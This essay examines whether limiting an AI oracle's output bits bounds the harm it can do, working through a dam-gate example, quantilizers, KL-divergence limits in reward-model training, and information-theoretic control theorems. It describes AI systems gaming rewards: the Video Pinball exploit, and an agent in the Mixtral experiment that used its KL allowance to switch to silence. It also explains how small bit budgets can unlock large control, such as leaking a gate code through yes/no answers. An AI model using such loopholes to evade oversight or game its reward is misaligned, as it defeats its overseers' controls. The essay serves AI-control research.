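If the two outcomes are swapped, so that every case that ended harmlessly now ends in catastrophe and vice versa, the probability of catastrophe becomes 99% after "yes" and 98% after "no". The expected harm from consulting the AI rises from 10 million to 990 million if the answer is "yes", and from 20 million to 980 million if it is "no". The possible answers and their frequencies stay the same. So does the mutual information between answer and outcome, because it is a sum over outcomes of terms that contain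 only probabilities, and swapping the outcomes' names only reorders the terms. Min-entropy leakage and capacity don't change either, because they use sums and maxima of probabilities, which don't depend on the names.

Any rule that calculates a ceiling on harm from the number of bits must give the same ceiling in both cases, because the number of bits is the same. The ceiling must therefore be at least 990 million, even for the AI whose answers lead to an expected harm of at most 20 million.

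In the example with two outcomes, the difference between "yes" and "no" is 10 million both before and after the exchange, and only its direction changes. With a wider choice of outcomes, the size changes too. If someone unplugs a cable that carries one bit from the AI to a desk lamp and plugs it into the motor that moves the dam's gates, the AI still sends each signal as often as before, but the difference between its two answers grows from a fraction of a penny's worth of electricity to 1,000 million on a flood night.

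Shannon left meaning out on purpose, so he would not have regarded this as a flaw. The argument also leaves open whether a limit on bits could guarantee some degree of safety once we know what is at stake and who or what receives the answer.

### Causal influence in bits

Mutual information may be the wrong measure because it measures association, and a measure of causal influence might do better. Mutual information is symmetric, so an answer carries as many bits about a flood as the flood carries about the answer. It therefore can't show which of two things influences the other, or whether both have a common cause.

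Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, start from the way hydrologists trace water. They put a dye into the river that doesn't occur there naturally and see where it turns up. The counterpart for information is to set a variable by intervention and see what changes downstream. For an answer Y and an outcome Z, their information flow is

I(Y → Z) = Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y) Σ<sub>z</sub> p(z|do(y)) log<sub>2</sub> [ p(z|do(y)) / Σ<sub>y′</sub> p(y′) p(z|do(y′)) ].

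This is the mutual information one would find if answers were set by intervention, each as often as usual but regardless of the circumstances that normally lead to it.

In one of their examples, two devices copy the same coin toss. The devices share one bit of mutual information, but the flow between them is zero because setting one by hand doesn't change the other. In another example, two devices alternate between 0 and 1 and always show opposite values. Either each device copies the other's last value, or each flips its own. The records are identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can tell the two cases apart. The flow from one device to the other is one bit if they copy each other and zero if they don't.

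In the dam example, the loss is zero every night with a truthful adviser, so the mutual information between the answer and the loss is also zero. Someone who looked only at the recorded losses would wrongly conclude that the answer has no influence. To compute the information flow, we instead force the answer to be "open" on a random 2% of nights and "stay closed" on the rest. Losses of 50 million and 1,000 million can then occur, with different probabilities after each answer, and the information flow is about 0.14 bits.

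Janzing and colleagues object that information flow can also miss an influence. If floods came on half of all nights and both mistakes cost 100 million, forcing either answer would lead to the same probabilities of loss, so the flow would be zero. They propose measuring the strength of a causal link by cutting it and giving the receiver a random substitute for the real signal, drawn with the same overall frequencies but independent of everything else. The strength is the KL divergence between the original probabilities and those after the cut, which is an average, in bits, of how far one distribution departs from the other. In their example, a vaccine works less well in old people, who ask for it more often. Cutting the link between wanting the vaccine and getting it means giving out the same number of doses at random, and the measure shows how much this changes the pattern of infections.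 If one variable is the only cause of another and they have no common cause, the strength equals their mutual information.

If floods come on half of nights, the truthful adviser's link to the loss has a strength of one bit, as one would hope. If they come on 2% of nights, the strength is 0.14 bits. So this measure detects the influence both in the accounts that show no losses and in the case where the averages cancel out.

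The strength of a link still doesn't measure the stakes or whether the link helps or harms the operator. It is 0.14 bits for both the truthful adviser and the inverting one. If we cut the truthful adviser's link, the operator hears "open" on a random 2% of nights, and his expected cost rises from zero to about 20.6 million a night. If we cut the inverting adviser's link, he hears "open" on a random 98% of nights, and his expected cost falls by the same amount, from 69 million to about 48.4 million.

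Information flow does worse here, because it is lower for the inverting adviser, which costs 69 million a night, than for the truthful one (about 0.10 bits compared with 0.14). Larger losses wouldn't change any of these figures, because the formulas include only the probability of each loss, not its size.

### Which figure to report

An inspector needs different figures for different purposes. The dam's values in this table are for the truthful adviser.

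| Purpose | Measure | Value at the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Certify what the cable can pass, whatever the AI does | log<sub>2</sub> of the answer set | 1 bit |
| Describe how varied the answers are in practice | Shannon entropy | 0.14 bits |
| Rate a forecaster whose subject has known odds | mutual information | 0.14 bits |
| Protect a secret from one good guess | min-entropy leakage | 0.03 bits |
| Protect a secret when nobody knows the odds | capacity | 1 bit |
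| Check whether the answers influence the outcome at all | strength of the causal link | 0.14 bits |
| Compare the cost of two answers | difference in expected loss | 29 million on an average night, 1,000 million in a flood |
| Judge the risk of a particular disaster | change in its probability | 2 percentage points on an average night, 100 in a flood |

Janzing and colleagues prefer to measure influence with mutual information, which they regard as the influence a variable actually has, rather than capacity, which they regard as the influence it could have. Capacity also counts settings that rarely or never occur, so it is hard to estimate from limited data. Their preference is sensible for a scientist describing how a system normally runs. A safety inspector should usually prefer the potential influence, because the combination she worries about, the advice "stay closed" on a flood night,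 never occurs in the log of an adviser that has been truthful so far.

To approve the oracle, she needs the figures for cost and the probability of disaster, calculated separately for flood nights and dry nights. These take more work than the other figures. Counting the answers requires a list, and estimating mutual information requires a long enough log, but estimating the difference between two interventions requires either a model of the river and the operator or a trial with randomly assigned answers.

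She also has to state what she is comparing the answer with. Always answering "open" costs 49 million a night more than telling the truth, 29 million more than giving no advice, and 20 million less than inverting the truth. If the operator already opened the gates every night without being told to, the same AI would cost him no more than giving no advice.

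## Deriving what a limit on information guarantees about harm

Limiting the number of answers an AI can give does limit the harm they can do, provided that we know how much harm random answers would do. Suppose the AI is secretly replaced with a machine that picks from the permitted answers evenly at random, and the receiver still trusts them. The expected harm is then the random-answer baseline, which at the dam is the 34.5 million a night expected from following a fair coin. An AI with N permitted answers can't cause more than N times the baseline in expected harm, however much it knows and whatever its goals.

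### The proof

Let w stand for the circumstances in which the AI answers, including everything it might know about them. Let L(y, w) be the expected loss in those circumstances under do(y), and assume that no loss is negative. The most harmful AI possible knows w and always picks the answer with the largest loss. Since the largest of several non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum,

max<sub>y</sub> L(y, w) ≤ Σ<sub>y</sub> L(y, w) = N × [ (1/N) Σ<sub>y</sub> L(y, w) ].

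The part in square brackets is the average loss from a random answer in circumstances w. Averaging both sides over all circumstances gives

E[max<sub>y</sub> L(y, W)] ≤ N × B,

where B is the random-answer baseline. An AI that knows less, or means well, can only do less harm than the AI on the left side.

The dam example reaches this limit, since the inverting adviser costs 69 million a night, exactly twice as much as the coin. This happens because only one of the two answers costs anything on a given night, so the largest loss equals the sum of the losses.

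The proof doesn't work if losses can be negative. Suppose an AI chooses between two funds, one of which will gain 100 while the other loses 100. A random choice has an expected loss of zero, so the ceiling, which is twice that, is also zero, but a malicious AI loses 100 every time. We can fix this by measuring losses from the best possible outcome, so that the good fund counts as 0 and the bad one as 200. The random-choice baseline is then 100 and the ceiling 200, which is correct, but the baseline no longer looks harmless.

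The receiver must also react to a random answer as he would to the AI's. If a trial gave the dam operator random answers and he noticed after a week that they were rubbish, he would stop following them, and the trial would understate the baseline.

Unlike a ceiling calculated from bits alone, this one depends on the stakes and the receiver, because the baseline depends on both. In the example where "yes" leads to catastrophe 1% of the time and "no" 2%, at a cost of 1,000 million, the baseline is 15 million and the ceiling is 30 million. If we swap the harmless and catastrophic outcomes, the baseline becomes 985 million and the ceiling 1,970 million. This ceiling is higher than the cost of the catastrophe itself, so it places no useful limit on the expected harm.

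### When the bound is worth having

We can bound the chance of a disaster, instead of the harm it does, by setting the loss to 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a hospital asks an AI which of 1,024 licensed medicines to test next against a new disease, and a random choice has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to some particular disaster. The answer carries ten bits, so even a malicious AI can raise the chance only to 1,024 in a billion, or about one in a million. Many people would accept that risk, and they wouldn't have to trust the AI or understand how it works.

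But they would have to trust the figure of one in a billion, which no feasible trial could establish. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below 3/n. A thousand uneventful trials would therefore leave open a baseline of three in a thousand, and multiplying that by 1,024 gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. Reaching one in a billion would take three billion trials without a disaster. In practice, confidence in a baseline this low has to come from understanding what each answer would lead to, or from long experience with similar choices.

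The bound is also useless if random answers are already dangerous. At the dam, deciding by coin flip would result in water going over the top on 1% of nights. The bound for the AI is twice that, or 2%, which is also the chance of a flood on any given night. The AI could therefore turn every flood into a disaster and still be within the bound.

The bound guarantees nothing for free text because N is so large. There are about 10<sup>1431</sup> messages of 1,000 characters using 26 letters and a space. Nearly all are gibberish that nobody would act on, so the baseline is tiny, but it has to be smaller than one in 10<sup>1431</sup> for the bound to help. If even one message would certainly cause a disaster, the baseline is at least 1/N, so the bound, which is N times the baseline, is at least 1. The same is true of a short list of answers if one of them would certainly cause a disaster.

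Many short answers can be as bad as a long one. Thirty yes-or-no answers have 2<sup>30</sup> possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion, so if the baseline probability of harm is one in a billion, the bound no longer guarantees anything. We don't need this factor if the losses add up from night to night, because we can then apply the bound to each night separately. The losses from a month of malicious advice are at most twice those from a month of coin tosses, or 2,070 million instead of 1,035 million. We need the larger factor when the harm depends on the combination of answers. For example, the reservoir overflows after eleven nights with the gates closed. A coin comes up "stay closed" eleven times in a row once in 2,048 attempts, while an AI can cause an overflow every time by giving that answer each night. This raises the probability by a factor of 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, which is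 again the most the bound allows.

### Harm compared with not asking

A low multiple of the baseline can still be much worse than never consulting the AI. Suppose the dam's answer set contained only "open halfway" and "open fully", and on a summer night either would flood a campsite downstream, at a cost of 5 million. If nobody consulted the AI, the gates would stay closed and the campsite would not flood. The baseline is 5 million and the ceiling is 10 million, so the AI can cause a loss of 5 million every time and stay well within the ceiling. The guarantee compares a malicious choice with a random one, but here the harm comes from following any answer on the list.

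A similar proof can cover the comparison with silence if we change what it counts. For each answer, take the extra loss compared with giving no answer, and count it as zero if the answer helps:

max(0, L(y, w) − L(∅, w)),

where ∅ again stands for no answer. This quantity is never negative, so N times its average over random answers limits the expected extra harm from asking. With the original answers at the dam, "stay closed" never adds any harm, because the operator would have kept the gates closed anyway. "Open" adds 50 million on dry nights. A random answer therefore adds 24.5 million on average, and the ceiling is 49 million. The inverting adviser costs 69 million, compared with 20 million for no adviser, so it reaches this ceiling as well.

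This version is usually more useful to an inspector because she is deciding whether people should ask the AI at all. It requires knowing what the receiver would do without an answer in every circumstance where the answer might matter.

### A matching theorem about secrets

Researchers who study leaks from computer systems have a theorem of the same kind. It concerns an observer who sees an output and uses it to guess at a secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, described what the observer wants with a gain function, g(a, x), which gives the value of taking action a when the secret is x. This covers a thief who needs the whole password, a thief who is content with half of it, and one who gets several tries. Without seeing any output, the observer takes the action with the highest expected gain:

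V<sub>g</sub> = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) g(a, x).

The observer who sees the output can choose a different action for each output y, and expects to gain

Σ<sub>y</sub> max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) p(y|x) g(a, x).

Let m(y) be the highest probability of output y under any secret. If no gain is negative, replacing p(y|x) with m(y) cannot make the sum smaller. We can then take m(y) outside, which leaves V<sub>g</sub>. So seeing the output multiplies the expected gain by at most Σ<sub>y</sub> m(y). The logarithm of this sum is the capacity for min-entropy leakage. Each m(y) is at most 1, so the factor is at most the number of possible outputs.

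In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel (2019) calls the result the "miracle" theorem and credits Alvim and colleagues with the proof. The result is surprising because one number, calculated without knowing what the observer wants or believes, limits the benefit to every such observer. Suppose a prize of 1,000 lies in one of 1,024 boxes. A guess is worth 0.98 on average. A one-bit hint that rules out half of the boxes raises this to 1.95, and no one-bit hint can more than double the value of a guess.

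The limit even covers secrets that a program never mentions. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a man who uses the same password for Facebook and Twitter. He has to change his Facebook password to a different one, and somebody then learns of one letter that isn't in the new password. That reveals something about the old password, which still opens his Twitter account. The paper shows how to bound such leaks without knowing which other secrets might be involved. The guarantee for oracles is similarly general, because it doesn't require a list of what the AI knows.

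Both proofs work only if the amounts are never negative, and gains can easily be negative. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) allows gain functions to have negative values for losses from a wrong guess, but states the capacity theorem only for gain functions without negative values. The dam shows why this restriction is necessary. Suppose the operator gains nothing if he keeps the gates closed, gains 1,000 million if he opens them in a flood, and loses 50 million if he opens them on a dry night. Without a forecast, his best choice is to keep them closed, so his expected gain is zero. The truthful adviser raises it to 20 million a night, which isn't any multiple of zero.

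The ratio can also be finite but very large. If a needless opening cost 20.4 million instead of 50 million, opening the gates every night would gain an average of 8,000 a night. Opening them only before floods would still gain an average of 20 million a night. One bit would then multiply the operator's expected gain by 2,500, although the theorem would limit the factor to two if he could never lose money.

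Measuring the benefit by subtraction avoids dividing by zero, but the result depends on the stakes. The one-bit hint about the boxes adds 0.98 to the expected gain if the prize is 1,000, and nearly a million if the prize is a billion.

In this theory the adversary receives the message, but a malicious oracle sends it, like the adversary in Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider's *Quantification of integrity*. The theorem still applies if we treat the AI as an observer of the river, its answer as its guess, and the operator's loss as its gain. A malicious AI that knew nothing about the river would do best to say "open" every night, causing a loss of 49 million. Learning one bit can at most double that, to 98 million. This bound is correct but looser than the 69 million from the first proof.

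### Limiting how much likelier an answer can become

The random-answer baseline treats all answers equally, which makes little sense when some are routine and others bizarre. The limit that Gurkenglas proposed in the oracle contest, a ratio bound, is more flexible. Let Q be a reference distribution, such as the frequency with which experienced operators choose each action, and P the distribution of the AI's answers. The bound requires P(y) ≤ c × Q(y) for every y, in every circumstance. Multiplying by any non-negative loss and adding up gives

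expected loss under P ≤ c × expected loss under Q.

The factor-N proof is the special case in which Q gives each of N answers a probability of 1/N. Even an AI that always chooses the same answer makes that answer only N times as likely as it is under Q.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an AI around such a bound and called it a quantilizer. It ranks possible actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises her work, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% of actions has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the reference distribution, and using the top 1% raises the factor to 100. Taylor also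 showed that no strategy with the same guarantee serves the goal better.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples. If one apple in a very large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. Someone who looks for the best apple by a flawed standard may pick the rotten one every time. Suppose the heap has 10,000 apples and the rotten one looks the most delicious. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% has a one in 100 chance of taking it. That is 100 times the chance for a random pick from the whole heap, but much lower than for someone who always takes the most delicious-looking apple, who is certain to get the rotten one.

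A low-bandwidth oracle can do much the same job. People draw 1,024 plans at random from a trusted source, and the AI uses its ten bits to choose one. If one plan in a billion from that source is disastrous, the chance that the list contains a disastrous plan is about one in a million. The AI can only choose from the list, so the chance that it chooses a disastrous plan is no higher than that.

The guarantee is only as good as the reference distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. MIRI also says that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where the factors can multiply as they did at the reservoir, and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

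*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analysed the second problem. It divided an AI's true performance into an explicit reward, which the AI can see, and a hidden reward for everything the designer forgot to write down. If the hidden reward is never positive and human demonstrators lose at most k of it on average, a quantilizer loses at most k/q. But if the hidden reward can be arbitrarily large in either direction, the guarantee disappears. For example, half of the demonstrators' plans might have a hidden benefit of a million and the other half a hidden loss of a million, averaging zero. If the plans with the hidden loss also have the higher explicit reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only those. Carey found that only exact imitation of the demonstrators keeps a guarantee in this case, because the million could be any number.

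Carey then tried quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, training them on recorded human play. In one of them, Video Pinball, a player can score without end by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, which the designer wants to forbid. In all three, an AI that maximised the explicit reward scored well on it but badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better on the true reward. The strictest quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that his quantilizers were trained on a limited sample of play and only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

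*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that the benefits of making an AI optimise less strongly would outweigh the harm to its planning, which would be weaker everywhere, including where nothing is wrong. It describes training an AI to look only a short way ahead as more promising, and cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who used such training to prevent language-model agents from exploiting their reward over several steps. This training addresses the way repeated answers can combine to become dangerous, but it does so by changing what the AI learns to aim for rather than by limiting its influence.

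### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

Developers of language models often limit a different quantity, the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model:

D(P‖Q) = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y) log<sub>2</sub> [ P(y) / Q(y) ].

A ratio bound limits the largest of the ratios P(y)/Q(y), while a KL limit applies to the average of their logarithms. If no ratio exceeds c, the KL divergence can't exceed log<sub>2</sub> c. But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that every ratio is small, because one answer can become enormously more likely without raising the average much, as long as it remains rare.

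Suppose an AI gives an answer that costs a billion once in a million times, and otherwise gives answers that cost nothing. Its expected cost is 1,000 per answer. Now raise the chance of the costly answer to one in a thousand and scale down all the others to make room. The KL divergence is

0.001 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.001 / 0.000001) + 0.999 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.999 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.0085 bits.

The expected cost rises to a million, a thousand times as much, for less than a hundredth of a bit.

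A one-bit limit on KL divergence allows the probability of the harmful answer to rise from one in a million to nearly 7%. A ratio bound of two, which corresponds to one bit of choice, would hold it to two in a million. To keep the probability below one in a thousand with a one-bit KL limit, the reference distribution would have to give the harmful answer a probability of less than one in 10<sup>304</sup>. Readers of a safety argument should therefore check which quantity "one bit" refers to.

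### Heavy tails

The damage a small KL divergence permits depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how heavy tails affect reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a base model in KL divergence. The KL limit is supposed to stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors.

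Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL limit doesn't bound the average reward when rewards are heavy-tailed. However high the target and however small the limit, some distribution within the limit reaches the target on average. They construct it by choosing a very high reward t and raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for a fixed c. This alone contributes at least c to the average. The KL divergence is about c/t times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, that product shrinks to zero as t grows.

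The table applies the construction with c = 10 to a heavy tail, where the probability of a reward above t is 1/t<sup>3</sup>, and a light tail, where it is e<sup>−t</sup>. In each row, the construction raises the average reward by at least 10.

| Rewards made more common | New probability | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.22 bits | 14.3 bits |
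| above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 bits | 14.4 bits |

With the light tail, choosing a rarer event doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward, so a KL limit restrains that average. The limit restrains it less with the heavy tail as the reward becomes more extreme.

If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the trained model can earn an enormous reward while its responses are no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. But they also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty on KL divergence makes the responses better without limit, provided that their quality has no upper limit.

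To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random text sequences with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random text. They also searched for sequences with unusually high Starling rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (about 19 bits) and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

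This is fairly good evidence that those two models don't have the problem, but it can't rule out a very rare sequence with a huge reward, because there are more than 10<sup>2000</sup> sequences to search. The assumption of independence also looks wrong. In earlier experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues found that too much optimisation lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that responses with large errors also tend to be worse in other ways, and conclude that the KL limit alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked.

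The same mathematics applies if the extreme values are losses instead of rewards. An oracle with a finite answer set has a largest loss, so its loss distribution can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But a finite set can behave in much the same way, as in the example where one answer has a loss of a billion.

### When the reference only imitates people

So far the reference distribution has been one that people trust. In practice it is often a model trained to imitate trusted people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that staying close to such a model may not keep an AI close to the people. Suppose the dam's operators would never open the gates during a regatta. A model trained on few regattas might give opening them a probability of one in a thousand. It would still be an excellent imitation by the usual measure, since the KL divergence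 from the operators to the model is less than 0.002 bits. An AI that copies the model perfectly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite one from the operators, because it sometimes opens the gates during a regatta.

Their main theorem concerns situations that have never come up. An ideal imitator would consider every pattern a computer program could describe and give more weight to shorter programs. One pattern is "behave like the operators until the first snowfall on a public holiday, and then do whatever earns the most reward". If it has never snowed on a public holiday, the records fit that pattern as well as they fit "always behave like the operators". The imitator can't rule out the pattern with the exception, and gives it less weight only because the exception takes extra code to describe.

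If the extra code is 200 bits long, the strange pattern has at least 2<sup>−200</sup> times the weight of the ordinary one. Switching to it when the snow falls adds at most about 200 bits of KL divergence, and the AI can pursue reward from then on without adding more. An AI with a lifetime limit of 10 bits could still switch with a probability of about 5%. A ratio bound of 1,024, which also corresponds to 10 bits, would keep that probability negligible.

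More data about the operators barely helps. It makes simple events that have never happened harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of the argument. An AI played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The AI earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, and had to stay within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral's own behaviour over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the AI learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward. The AI used much of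 its 20 nats early in the conversation to establish the silence, and continuing it used almost none. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently.

A KL divergence of 10 nats is roughly enough to make certain something that originally happened once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the AI was probably much further from human teachers than from the model that imitated them. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the AI with 20 nats about 89% of the time. In longer conversations, empty responses were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Developers should therefore set a limit for the whole conversation rather than for each word.

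The experiment shows an AI using a small allowance to switch an imitator to simple, non-human behaviour. It doesn't test the whole theorem, which is about an ideal reasoner that no computer can run, and the resulting behaviour, silence towards a student, is not catastrophic.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the operators that is still reasonably plausible. If one of those models is correct, no action gets a higher probability than the operators would give it, so a KL limit relative to this reference is at least as strict as one relative to the operators. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks a human for help. On the first snowy holiday, the models' predictions would differ and the AI would probably ask. Cohen and colleagues had no practical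 way to compute such a reference for a large language model, and they were reluctant to substitute a handful of separately trained models where a mistake could be catastrophic.

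## Checking whether one bit of knowledge can give more than one bit of control

The bounds derived so far depend on a baseline that somebody has to estimate. An inspector's job would be easier if control could also be measured in bits, and learning one bit gave a receiver at most one bit of control. A counterexample from 2023 shows that this limit fails in the cases that matter most, although a theorem about control systems comes close to establishing it.

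### What looking is worth to a controller

An open-loop controller, such as a hand brake, does the same thing whatever state the system is in. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, measures the system and acts on the result. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd asked how much better a closed-loop controller can do. They measured success by how much entropy the controller removes, or how much more predictable it makes the system.

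Let X be the state of the system beforehand, X′ its state afterwards, and C the controller's action. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub><sup>max</sup> + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy the controller removes. The first term on the right is the most that any open-loop controller could remove, and the second is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action. So each bit a controller learns and uses lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy.

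The proof that Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give takes only a few steps. Consider just the occasions on which the controller chooses one particular action, c. On those occasions it does exactly what an open-loop controller would do if it always chose c and the system always started in one of the states that lead to c. It therefore can't remove more than ΔH<sub>open</sub><sup>max</sup> from the entropy that remains once we know c. Averaging over all the actions gives

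H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH<sub>open</sub><sup>max</sup>.

Knowing the action can't increase uncertainty on average, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C). Substituting this inequality and rearranging gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information between X and C.

The paper's running example is a controller that can either leave a binary digit alone or flip it. Without reading the digit, the controller can't make it any more predictable. If it reads the digit first, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0. The dam works the same way if we let the digit be 0 when the position of the gates suits the river that night and 1 when it doesn't. With the gates closed, the digit is 1 on the 2% of nights when a flood comes, and opening the gates flips it.

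| Adviser | Nights with the gates wrong | Entropy removed | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0% | 0.14 bits | 0 |
| Inverts the truth | 100% | 0.14 bits | 69 million |
| Always answers "stay closed" | 2% | 0 | 20 million |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | −0.86 bits | 34.5 million |

By this measure the inverting adviser controls the dam as well as the truthful one, because gates that are set wrong every night are perfectly predictable. A city certain to be destroyed tomorrow has no more entropy, in this sense, than one certain to be safe. The coin comes last in the table for entropy, yet following it leads to half the losses of following the inverting adviser. Touchette and Lloyd write that limiting entropy is only a prerequisite for control.

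The theorem does limit one kind of control. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow whatever the controller does. If they double every second, the controller has to learn at least one bit a second to stop them growing. An AI that answers one yes-or-no question a day could not hold such a system steady by its answers alone. Unfortunately, people usually want the AI to hold things steady, and letting a chaotic system go out of control takes no information.

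### Wentworth's conjecture

In 2023 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a stronger and more useful conjecture, that observing N more bits lets a system perform at most N more bits of optimisation. Other people had already found that there is no such limit when dr s (2023) took up the question in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*.

Wentworth measured optimisation by a controller's ability to achieve whatever goal it is given. The controller receives a random goal G and chooses an action A. The action and some feature of the world, O, together determine an outcome Y. If an onlooker can read three bits of the goal from the outcome, the controller has three bits of control, enough to bring about any one of eight outcomes. Formally, the amount of control is the maximum mutual information I(G;Y) over all ways of choosing actions. The conjecture compares a controller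 that sees O with one that doesn't. The onlooker doesn't see O in either case.

Wentworth's first example has the same structure as the three binary variables of Janzing and colleagues. O is a fair coin toss, and Y is 1 exactly when A and O differ (XOR). A controller that can't see O has no control over Y, while one that sees O can choose Y's value. Observing one bit therefore adds one bit of control, as the conjecture predicts.

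Now suppose the controller can send a message of a million bits, but the message gets through only if it comes with the right 50-bit password, which is random. If the password is wrong, the outcome is a string of zeros. A controller that doesn't know the password has one chance in 2<sup>50</sup> of guessing it, so on average it gets about

1,000,000 × 2<sup>−50</sup> ≈ 0.000000001 bits

through. A controller that sees the password gets a million bits through. Fifty bits of observation have raised its control from a billionth of a bit to a million bits, and the conjecture is false.

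One bit of knowledge can add far more than one bit of control. Suppose a machine accepts commands that are a million bits long. On half of all days it obeys only even-numbered commands, and on the rest only odd-numbered ones. If someone doesn't know which kind of day it is, the machine will ignore half of their commands, which leaves them about 500,000 bits of control. Someone who does know has 999,999 bits, about half a million more.

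### Why both results are true

The password example doesn't refute Touchette and Lloyd's result, even though a little knowledge makes an enormous difference there, because they define the open-loop term as the most entropy any open-loop controller could remove from *any* starting distribution, including very convenient ones.

To apply the theorem, let the system consist of the password and a million-bit register that the message overwrites. One possible starting distribution has the password fixed at fifty zeros and the register completely random. An open-loop controller that always types fifty zeros gets in every time and can set the whole register, which removes a million bits of entropy. The open-loop term is therefore at least a million bits before the controller has learned anything, and the 50 bits of information about the password raise the bound to at least 1,000,050 bits. A controller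 that sees a random password and sets the register stays below this bound.

The theorem still holds because it attributes the million bits to the system and only 50 to the controller's knowledge. This is the wrong comparison for somebody worried about what the controller will do, because the password is random and nobody can get in without learning it.

*Proof Explained*, a step-by-step account of the theorem, shows that it would be false if both controllers had to start from the same distribution. It describes a system whose state is a string of five binary digits. If the controller enters the matching string, the state becomes 00000. If it enters any other, the state becomes a random one of the other 31 strings. Suppose the state starts as one of two strings with equal probability, so that there is just one bit to learn. A controller that learns it always matches the string and removes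 that one bit of entropy. The best a controller can do without it is to guess, and half the time it scrambles the state. The final entropy is then

1 + ½ log<sub>2</sub> 31 ≈ 3.48 bits,

so the guesser has added 2.48 bits of disorder. The difference between the two controllers is 3.48 bits, and one bit of knowledge accounts for all of it. With longer strings the difference would be larger.

### A short answer as a key

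An AI's answer is an observation for the person who receives it. Limiting the AI's output therefore limits what that person learns from the AI, but not the channels they can then use.

Suppose a remote-control system at the dam obeys any message that starts with the right six-digit code. A contractor has a transmitter but not the code, and he can ask yes-or-no questions of an AI that knows it. He can work out the whole code, piece by piece, with 20 questions. He can then send the gates instructions of any length, and nobody monitoring the AI's output will see them because they don't come from the AI. If he had already narrowed the code down to two candidates, and the system locked after one wrong attempt, a single answer would give him the same control.

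This is consistent with the bound of N times the random-answer baseline, because twenty random answers would give him the right code about once in a million attempts, and the bound allows the AI to multiply that chance by 2<sup>20</sup>. But the bound limits only how much the AI can raise his chance of getting in, not the damage, which depends on what the transmitter can do once he is in.

The AI needn't intend any of this. It might regard the questions as a test of its memory.

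### Who built the lock, and who knows what it opens

The obvious objection to the password example is that it is contrived. The million-bit channel already existed, and someone had deliberately locked it. If the world generally worked like that, people could do magic by saying the right short phrase.

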